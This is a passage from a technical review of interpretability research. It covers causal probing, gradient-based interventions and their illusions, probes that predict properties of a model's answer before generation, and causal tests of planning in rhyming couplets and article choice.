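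Shafran and Geva also apply the formula to later tokens, adding up the effects over several output positions while keeping the tokens in between fixed. They counted fewer than ten positions because the measured effects shrank quickly with distance. For a rhyme word that a probe can read before the line begins, this calculation leaves out any influence on the rhyme that comes through the choice of the words in between.

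### Probes restricted to effective directions

The same team used these findings to build what they call causal probes. For each concept, they averaged the model's sensitivity to each direction over many texts and kept the 128 directions with the most capacity. They trained an ordinary linear probe whose weight vector had to be a combination of those directions.

The restricted probes detected the concepts slightly less accurately, with a median of 90.4% instead of 93.8%, but adding their directions during generation steered the models better. The steering score is the harmonic mean of another language model's ratings of how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median improvement in this score was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Most of the gain came from clearer expression.

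Differences in means often performed about as well as the restricted probes, so the simpler method may be enough for steering alone. Much of a standard probe's direction can help it classify without affecting the output, which matters more for causal probing. If an intervention along such a direction has no effect, the researcher should check whether the direction can affect the output before concluding that the model does not use the property. The model should also give the relevant words in the test sentence a reasonable probability before the intervention.

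In a 2026 study cited by Tanyel and Ayvaz, Konrad and colleagues used a linear probe to read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the model's moral verdicts, and the framing had no measurable effect on those verdicts.

### Using the model's own gradient

HDMI, the probe-free method from Khorasani and colleagues, avoids the mismatch between probe and output. It follows the gradient of the difference between two of the model's logits. To turn "locks" into "lock", the researcher maximises

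*m*(*h*) = logit("lock") − logit("locks")

by repeatedly replacing *h* with *h* + *α*∇*m*. If several words are acceptable, such as "is" and "was" against "are" and "were", the objective adds up the logits on each side.

By default, HDMI changes the final hidden state *h*. The logits are a linear function of *h*, so the gradient of the logit difference between "lock" and "locks" is the same at every step. It is *d* = *w*(lock) − *w*(locks), the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix *W*. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, among all changes to *h* of length at most *ε*, a step of length *ε* along *d* raises the logit difference most, by *ε* times the length of *d*. A step of the same length along *w*(lock), which aims only to raise the logit of "lock", changes the difference by that amount multiplied by the cosine of the angle between *d* and *w*(lock).

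That cosine can be negative. If the row for "lock" is (1, 0) and the row for "locks" is (2, 0), a step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises "lock" by 1 and "locks" by 2, so it favors "locks". A milder form of the problem appeared in practice. On agreement sentences with Llama 3 8B, completeness was 0.94 with the logit difference as the objective and 0.74 with the target logit alone. Selectivity was 0.81 in both cases.

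The table compares the reliability of HDMI with that of three probe-based methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Pythia-70M. The first task uses Wikipedia sentences, and the other tasks come from *CausalGym*.

| Task | Model | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
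| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Llama | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Pythia | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Subordinate clause, with a prepositional phrase | Llama | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Subordinate clause, with a prepositional phrase | Pythia | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Question word and missing subject | Llama | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
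| Question word and missing subject | Pythia | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

HDMI usually scores highest, but the abstract's claim that it does so "consistently" is too strong. On the missing-subject task in Llama, HDMI changed the target completely but had a selectivity of only 0.47. The appendix lists PGD's reliability for Pythia on the first task as 0.47 instead of 0.61, apparently repeating the Llama figure.

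Selectivity is a weak test in part of this comparison. For the *CausalGym* tasks, the property to hold fixed was the type of the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens. Sentences like "John walked because" have no preposition, so a probe can always give the same answer. All four methods have a selectivity of exactly 1 on the task that uses such sentences.

### What HDMI can prove

At the final layer, HDMI can change the choice between any two words whose rows in *W* differ, because it computes a state from which the model will output the other word. This would work even on a model that had never represented the number of the subject, so the changed verb isn't evidence that the model uses subject number.

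Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI only with validation probes on the altered state, and don't measure its effect on the generated text. This avoids counting the output that HDMI optimises as a success, but the probe results are hard to separate from that output. A final-layer probe for subject number may be detecting the verb's number instead, as in BERT, so changing the state to favour the plural verb "lock" should also make the probe predict "plural".

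The size of the intervention also matters. The theorem compares steps of limited length, but the procedure has no such limit. With the listed settings of 30 steps at *α* = 1, the final state moves by 30*d* and the logit difference rises by 30 times the squared length of *d*. Comparing that rise with the total effect of changing "boy" to "boys" would show whether the intervention stays within the range that real sentences produce.

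HDMI could provide better evidence in earlier layers if the researcher tests something the objective doesn't include. If pushing the state towards "lock" also made a later "themselves" more likely than "himself", with the text between them held fixed, the altered state would probably encode more than a preference for one verb.

The lookahead variant, LA-HDMI, changes states so that the model produces target words several steps later. Selecting a token is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so the method replaces the selected token's vector with an average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Language models aren't trained on such averages, and feeding them in quickly ruins the text. Khorasani and colleagues therefore use a very low softmax temperature to generate the text, which puts nearly all the weight on one token, and a temperature near 1 to compute the gradient.

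The lookahead objective adds up the logit differences for all requested changes within a set number of steps. It can also include a term that favours the original next token. In one example, the user changed "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", and the model wrote "we were". In another, a change from "his" to "her" produced "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag", because the signal faded before it reached the subject. The researchers give only examples like these, with no overall success rate. Even a high success rate would not show that the model normally prepares for a later word, only that someone can steer it towards one.

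### Effects through unused routes

An intervention can also change the output by putting the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe work by Grant and colleagues (2026), who divide departures from normal states into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways and change behaviour. Neither high completeness nor a clear change in the verb rules this out.

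Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a single direction between two states can combine two directions that the model doesn't use together. The first, a disconnected direction, differs between the two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second, a dormant direction, can affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

In a two-number example, the state is (1, 0) for "boys" and (−1, 0) for "boy". Later layers use only the second number, so the choice of verb must come from elsewhere in the model. Copying the whole state from "boy" to "boys" changes only the first number, so it doesn't affect those layers. But swapping only the part along (1, 1)/√2 adds (−1, −1) to the "boys" state and gives (0, −1). The verb can now change because the swap uses the difference in the first number to change the second.

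Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which a model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to" with the right name. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, that seemed to encode the position of the names. Earlier work, however, had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's account, swapping the direction lowered the relevant logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP raised it by 8%.

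Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing, in Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary, that such effects can still be meaningful. One reason for the disagreement is that the same measurements can be described another way, which Makelov and colleagues also discuss. In the two-number example, swapping the part along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1), so the two parts have equal and opposite effects. One could say that both carry the subject's number and cancel each other out.

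Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely for real models. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a feature contains such a direction, so each of these MLPs would need a pair of signals that cancel. The algebra can't show whether these pairs exist. It would help to know whether the two parts ever vary separately on ordinary text, since a signal that always cancels is useless to a model.

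### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz generalise the problem by comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place. If the state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Methods that train for the largest effect will tend to find such parts.

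Changing part of the state can affect the output more than changing all of it. How much more depends on the angle *θ* between the full change in the state and the direction that the output depends on. If that direction is the same for all input pairs, the largest possible ratio of the two effects is ½(1 + 1/cos *θ*), which is about 1.2 at 45 degrees. The median angle measured just before the output was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At 90 degrees, changing the whole state has no effect, but changing part of it still can, as in the example with "boys".

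The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the whole state just before the output has exactly the total effect. Directions found by distributed alignment search with the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. On pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, these directions changed the verb's log odds by 1.2 to 2.1 times the total effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the total effect, the result was typically within 3% of it.

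In earlier layers of six smaller models, swapping the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Much of the extra effect came from changes in how strongly later positions attended to the altered one. At 4,300 places, swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was swapped too, but swapping the learned direction did. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

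Swapping along one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, even when the direction wasn't trained. Swapping along the difference in means gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect in total, and swapping along the model's gradient gave 0.93 times, but swapping along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. This makes the good results of distributed alignment search on *CausalGym* harder to interpret. Its median score there was two to three times that of swapping the whole state, so part of its lead reflects what it was trained to maximise.

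Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, the excess is not additional evidence about that place in the model. If the whole state has no effect, a learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses that place. The comparison needs only a few extra runs per pair, so it is a sensible default.

Comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole state can't detect every illusion. In another example from Makelov and colleagues, a network writes its input along (1, 0, 1) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1). Swapping along the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state. The comparison can also make a faithful direction look suspect. In the name task, swapping along one direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.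 Makelov and colleagues still accept that direction as largely faithful to the model's computation, because further experiments traced its role inside the model.

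## Reading a planned output property before the first token

Researchers can train probes to predict properties not only of text the model has already read, but also of an answer it has yet to write, such as its length or the animal that will appear in a story. An early study, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), used single hidden states of GPT-J-6B to predict tokens two or more positions ahead. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time. Later work has moved from individual tokens to whole answers.

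### The procedure

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set out the general procedure in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. In one task, they give the model the first sentence of a story and prompt it to write a second sentence that introduces a new animal.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at the last prompt token. This is the pre-generation state, and there is one for each layer.
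2. Let the model write its answer.
3. Label the answer with a fixed rule, here by noting which animal appears.
4. Do this for many prompts and train a probe to predict the label from the saved state.
5. Test the probe on prompts it has not seen, and then on a different dataset for the same kind of task.

The property should not show in the first token of the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the pre-generation state is only one linear step away from the logits of that token. If a model began every refusal with "Sorry", a probe could predict refusals just by detecting that "Sorry" came next. Dong and colleagues therefore chose properties that cannot be inferred from the first token.

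The labels also depend on how the model selects tokens. If it samples them, the same prompt and pre-generation state can lead to many answers, and a probe can predict only what those answers have in common. Dong and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Each prompt then has a single answer, but its label doesn't show how close the second most probable token was in probability.

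### Stated, implied and open properties

A prompt can state a property of the answer, imply it or leave it open. A successful probe means something different in each case.

| The prompt | Example | What the probe may be detecting |
|---|---|---|
| States the property | "Answer in exactly three bullet points" | The instruction |
| Implies it | A maths problem that takes five steps to solve | The result of the model's own work on the problem, or just its wording and topic |
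| Leaves it open | A story that needs some animal | A choice the model already favours, or its habits and hints in the prompt |

When the prompt states the property, a successful probe shows little more than that the model has processed the instruction. Predicting whether the model will follow the instruction is more informative, since the instruction is then the same for every prompt. An implied property takes some computation to derive, and the probe may be detecting the result. Open properties come closest to what people usually mean by a plan, because the prompt does not determine them.

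In each case, the researcher needs to rule out a simpler explanation. If a model puts a rabbit in 60% of its stories, a probe that always predicts "rabbit" is right 60% of the time, so a useful probe has to beat this base rate. If stories that start at a pond tend to include a duck, a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt will also do well. A text baseline measures that classifier's performance. Prompt length should have its own baseline, because long prompts tend to contain harder problems and get longer answers.

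With the weights fixed, the prompt completely determines the pre-generation state, so comparing a probe with a text baseline cannot show that the state contains information the prompt lacks. Someone who could simulate the model on the prompt would match any probe. If a probe beats a simple text classifier, the model has probably done some computation that makes the property easier to read from the state than from the words.

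*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how much the choice of test prompts matters. Its probes predict which capabilities a request calls for. On the main test set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right for 94.0% of requests, and three text classifiers did so for 83.3 to 86.0%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's score fell to 60.5% and the classifiers' scores fell to between 35.9 and 38.6%. The gap between the probe and the classifiers is much wider on the misleading requests, but the probe's lower score there shows that it also relied partly on wording.

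### Six properties of an answer

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions. The probes had one hidden layer.

| Property | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | The animal, from four classes |
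| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | The option, from five |
| Answer confidence | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the model's stance matches the truth |

The "answer confidence" task measures correctness, despite its name. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models and less strongly for the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. They also beat it on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately, so they had not simply learned the peculiarities of one set of prompts. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

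The researchers kept the classes equally common, so the base rate can't explain their results. But they mainly compare those results with random guessing, not with a text classifier, so it is hard to tell how much of each result is due to the wording of the prompt. One of their multiple-choice examples says that Sammy wants to go where the people are and offers "populated areas" as an option. A model can work out this answer while processing the question, whether or not it plans the explanation that it writes first.

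The story task best tests an open choice, but even there the opening sentence may suggest an animal. A stricter test would use openings that suggest no animal, or compare the probe with a classifier given only the opening.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for character choice and correctness partway through the answers. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then works on local wording, and finally returns to the overall plan. The dip may have a simpler explanation, because they trained these probes on states from the end of the prompt, and states from the middle of a sentence may look different. Training new probes at each position would help distinguish these explanations. The study does not establish whether the information influences the answer. Later causal tests of rhymes, story plans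 and image layouts address that question.

### How long will the answer be?

Output length has stronger baselines. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports on linear probes trained to predict the number of tokens in an answer from the pre-generation states of three chat models. The paper compares the probes with the best constant guess, which is the median length in the test data. The table gives the average error in tokens for five of the paper's seven datasets. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH competition problems, and MMLU-Pro difficult multiple-choice questions.

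| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, constant | Llama, probe | Olmo 3 7B, constant | Olmo, probe | Mistral 7B, constant | Mistral, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up from 0 to *n* | 150.2 | 29.7 | 147.7 | 31.2 | 263.2 | 135.1 |
| Count down from *n* to 0 | 150.2 | 5.3 | 150.6 | 8.4 | 265.1 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 | 116.2 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 | 194.1 | 132.1 | 174.7 | 132.3 |
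| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 | 204.8 | 134.9 | 196.2 | 131.5 |

In the counting tasks, the prompt includes *n*, which fixes the length. On the natural-language datasets, where the length is at most implied, the probe's error is 57 to 88% of the constant guess's error, a modest improvement.

For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues measured how much of the probe's improvement over a constant guess could be explained by the prompt's text. The constant guess had an error of 58.7 tokens, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5, and the probe had an error of 42.3. Simple features of the text therefore account for half of the probe's advantage, and a stronger text-based predictor might account for more.

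They also estimated the smallest error that any predictor could achieve from the prompt alone. Because the model sampled its tokens, the length of its answer could vary for the same prompt. They had it answer each problem ten times and measured how far each answer's length was from the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and this limit, and the text regression closes 34%. An error of 42.3 tokens is therefore only 7.5 tokens above the estimated minimum.

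The length is not settled before the answer begins. Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to predict the number of remaining tokens at every position in the answer. They compared it with a countdown that starts from the initial estimate and subtracts one for each token. The new probe's error was lower by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, its error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown.

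These results cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. On a dataset of long reasoning problems, this limit excluded 31 to 37.5% of Llama's answers. The probe may therefore be much worse at predicting which answers will exceed it, and those are the answers for which a warning would be most useful.

Merzouk and colleagues then added the direction of the per-position probe to Llama's hidden states at layer 24. Average length on GSM8K rose from 227 to 283 tokens at the highest strength in their chosen range, and fell to 155 at the same strength in the opposite direction. At layers 8 and 16, length changed less consistently with strength. They did not run a control with random directions or check whether the maths was still correct. They also changed the state at every position, so the experiment does not test whether the estimate in the pre-generation state affects length. They say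 the result shows that the direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it.

### Abstentions and format errors

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes to predict, before generation, when a model would decline a question or break a required format. They trained the probes on the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 18 of 32. The system uses a prediction only when the probe is confident enough, and otherwise lets the model write its answer.

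The threshold is the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on a validation set are correct. Suppose the validation set has 200 prompts. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe makes 150 predictions and gets 120 right, or 80%. At 0.8, it makes 60 predictions and gets 54 right, or 90%. If no lower threshold reaches 90%, the system uses 0.8 and makes no prediction for the other 140 prompts.

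The system made predictions on over 15% of one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, and on 44% of another. It made predictions on 83% of a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. Harmful requests are often easy to recognise from their wording, so a text classifier might do about as well on that dataset.

Format errors were harder to predict. When the prompt required JSON, a structured data format, the system made predictions on more than 8% of prompts in two datasets and on none in the third. At least 84% of its predictions were correct. Accuracy should be compared with the base rate, particularly for format errors. If a model follows the format nine times out of ten, always predicting success is 90% accurate but never gives a warning. The important measures are how many of the failures the probe catches and how many false alarms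 it raises.

Ashok and May base their threshold on conformal prediction, a method with a mathematical guarantee. In the standard version, the researcher takes, say, 99 validation prompts and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the probe assigned to the right label. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new prompt, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the method returns the right label.

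This guarantee covers all prompts, and a prompt for which the method returns no label counts as a failure, so a system that returns no label for most prompts can't satisfy it. The threshold rule instead aims for 90% accuracy among the predictions the system does make. Ashok and May choose the threshold by checking accuracy on the validation set, so 90% is an estimate and not a guarantee. With 54 correct predictions out of 60, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 80 and 95%. On the JSON task, accuracy was 84%, below the target. Guaranteeing 90% would require a safety margin that depends on the number of validation prompts above the threshold.

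The same approach can save computation. When the model had to explain its reasoning before classifying a text, the probes often predicted the final label in advance. Across 27 datasets, using the probes' confident predictions reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. Predictions were less reliable for longer answers.

Ashok and May report that their probes could not predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They suggest that predicting this requires knowledge the model lacks. Dong and colleagues did predict correctness better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so whether a probe can do so probably depends on the questions and the model.

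### Correct code or easy problems

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems. The model's first attempt passed the tests for 40% of the problems. A linear probe on the model's hidden state before generation predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, which attempts would pass. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

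Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco used linear fits to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's token count, then subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842. This subtraction doesn't remove nonlinear effects of length, but three nonlinear models of prompt length did no better than 0.657, so prompt length can't explain most of the result.

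Problem difficulty might explain the probe's predictions. The problems range from easy to hard, and a probe that recognises hard ones will predict many failures without detecting anything about the code to come. Prompt length is only a rough measure of difficulty. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were too long, not because they were wrong. Testing easy, medium and hard problems separately would be a simple check for the effect of difficulty, though each group would have fewer examples.

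Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested the difficulty explanation on a 2.6-billion-parameter model and 1,164 synthetic logic questions. The baseline predicted correctness from six facts about each question, such as the number of proof steps, and the model's confidence in the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Its AUC was 0.681, and adding the pre-generation state raised this only to 0.709. Kirin concludes that, for this model and task, the prompt alone predicts little beyond difficulty.

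Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin did this with 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, using a probe on the hidden states up to the 48th token of reasoning. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did about as well, at 72%. The pre-generation state can't be tested this way, because it is the same for both answers.

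### Predicting which ingredients a recipe leaves out

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients in recipes. The usual prompt asks for a recipe without mentioning the ban, so the constraint comes from the model's weights. Agarwal then trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which of the ingredients each recipe would leave out.

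The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows the percentage of recipes that left out each ingredient, and the percentage accuracy of always making the same guess for that ingredient.

| Ingredient | Recipes without it | Accuracy of the best constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 19 | 81 |
| Butter | 73 | 73 |
| Heavy cream | 94 | 94 |
| Soy sauce | 72 | 72 |
| Sugar | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 65 | 77.4 |

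Guessing "left out" for every ingredient is right 65% of the time. Guessing "included" for garlic and "left out" for the other four is right 77.4% of the time, also without any information about the dish, and is the fairer baseline. The best probe, a multilayer one at layer 24, reached 83.8%, which is 18.8 points above the first baseline but only 6.4 above the second. Both probes scored exactly 77.4% at layer 8, and the linear probe at the final layer scored 68.4%, nine points below the fairer baseline.

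Nearly all of the best probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, where it gained 14 and 16 points. Agarwal points out that these are also the ingredients that vary most between cuisines. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce even without a ban, so the probe may be detecting the dish instead of the constraint.

The garlic figure is another reason for doubt, because recipes contained garlic 81% of the time, while the models that learned the ban left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. The labels therefore seem to come from a model that did not follow the ban, though the paper doesn't specify which model Agarwal probed. If the labels do come from such a model, the probe could hardly have detected the constraint.

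When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any probe. This is weak evidence about whether the model has access to its own plans, because a list of ingredients is practically a short version of the recipe, and the model could write it over many tokens while the probe had a single hidden state. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers, the chat models' estimates were only slightly related to the real lengths and were much worse than the probes' predictions. The two results may differ because a model can't estimate length by writing a short version of the answer.

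### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even a probe that beats every baseline may not be detecting a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful at later positions, even though it does not help predict the next token. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the information most useful for predicting the next token is also useful for later ones.

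The counting tasks of Merzouk and colleagues illustrate the difference, although they were designed for another purpose. Counting up to 200 and counting down from 200 produce answers of about the same length. A countdown starts with 200, so the model needs that number to predict the first token, whereas counting up always starts with 0. In all three models, the probes predicted the length much better for the countdown. In Llama, the error was 5.3 tokens for counting down and 29.7 for counting up. This fits the breadcrumbs explanation. But 29.7 is far below the constant guess's error of 150.2, so the state also contains information about the final number that the first token does not require. This information may be preparation for later tokens, or it may be left over from reading the number a few words earlier.

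Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations by changing how models are trained. In normal training, an error on a late token can change the computation at earlier positions, so the model can learn to prepare for later tokens. In their "myopic" training, each position learns only from the error on its own next token. If normal training produces much better predictions than myopic training, pre-caching must be valuable. For small models such as GPT-2, they found little evidence of pre-caching in ordinary text, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

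The distinction concerns why the information is there. Later positions could use either a breadcrumb or something the model had prepared for them, so an intervention might change the rest of the answer in both cases. Such a change therefore wouldn't show that training favoured preparation.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

A trained probe may do some of the computation itself. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoid this by measuring mutual information. This quantity states how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

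*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If *A* and *B* each take two values equally often and always match, knowing one determines the other, and the mutual information is one bit. If *A* and *B* are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Estimating this directly for thousands of continuous numbers is impractical. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore train a network to compress all of a prompt's hidden states into one code from a fixed list, so that a second network can roughly reconstruct the states from the code. They do the same for the final hidden state behind each output token. Then they count how often each pair of codes occurs together. The compression network never receives labels for the output property, so it can't learn to predict that property as a probe would.

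They applied the method to small models they had trained themselves. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code shared the most information with the state behind the first output token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. A second task gave the model a list of connections between numbered nodes and asked for a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The information did not fade in the same way on this task. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second than with the first.

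The path task helps separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Every answer begins with the same start node, so the model needs no information about the route to predict its first token. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they note that the node next to the goal may just be easier to determine.

Each problem had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. Among the problems the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's states revealed about the correct path the model did not take and about the decoy. In models with normal training, the states revealed 7.6 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy when the paths were short. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and these models found a correct path 60% of the time. The prompt's states therefore seem to contain information about more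 than the path the model eventually writes, which a probe for the chosen path alone would not detect.

Mutual information also has a baseline problem. If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines every later state, so the mutual information between the uncompressed states would be at its maximum for both a grammar and a path. The differences the researchers measured must therefore come from what the compression keeps. They accept that the absolute values mean little and compare values only within one experiment. But a compression that happened to preserve the nodes near the goal could produce the same pattern in a model that does not work backwards.

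## Testing whether a plan is used: rhyming couplets

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the first line sets the rhyme constraint, but the model writes most of the second line before it reaches the word that must rhyme. At the line break, the model has read everything that determines the rhyme but has not yet written any of the second line. Researchers can also use a pronouncing dictionary to check automatically whether the lines rhyme.

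The first line of a couplet sets the rhyme sound but not the word that ends the second line. After a line that ends in "fright", the model could end the next one with "night", "light" or "sight". It might select "night" at the line break and write a line that leads to it. Or it might write the line without regard to the rhyme and refer back to "fright" only when it generates the last word, which researchers call improvisation. Improvisation is easy for a transformer because every position can read from all earlier ones. Both strategies can produce the same couplet, so a correct rhyme doesn't show which one the model used.

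### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Instead of using probes, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Claude's MLPs. It replaces their neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature might stand for the word "rabbit", for example. They then draw an attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to a particular output word. Because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, they tested its predictions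 by changing the same features in Claude.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the second line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, "green" became much more likely. They tried this last intervention at each token, and it changed the final word only at the line break.

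The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" feature contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing it changed the wording to suit "habit". Lindsey and colleagues then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

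"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so this result shows that a feature at the line break can override the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model normally stores the planned word there. Suppressing "rabbit" is a better test, because it removes a feature that was already active without intervention. The 70% may also include some lines that don't end in the exact target word, since one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

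Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack some of the features, or that the model may not always plan. They also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. The rabbit couplet is therefore good evidence that this model sometimes plans, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

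### One representation, two effects

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of evidence into a definition. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output the word at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

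An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, makes explicit that a single representation must have both effects.

A probe's success does not establish either condition. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no planning. Forward planning alone is also not enough. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation has no effect on the word in between.

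With articles, the word in between does depend on the later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right continuation is "an" only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them chose "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

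In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an" in sentences that models had got right. Multiplying them by five raised that probability in sentences that models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. The 4B and 8B models responded too, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

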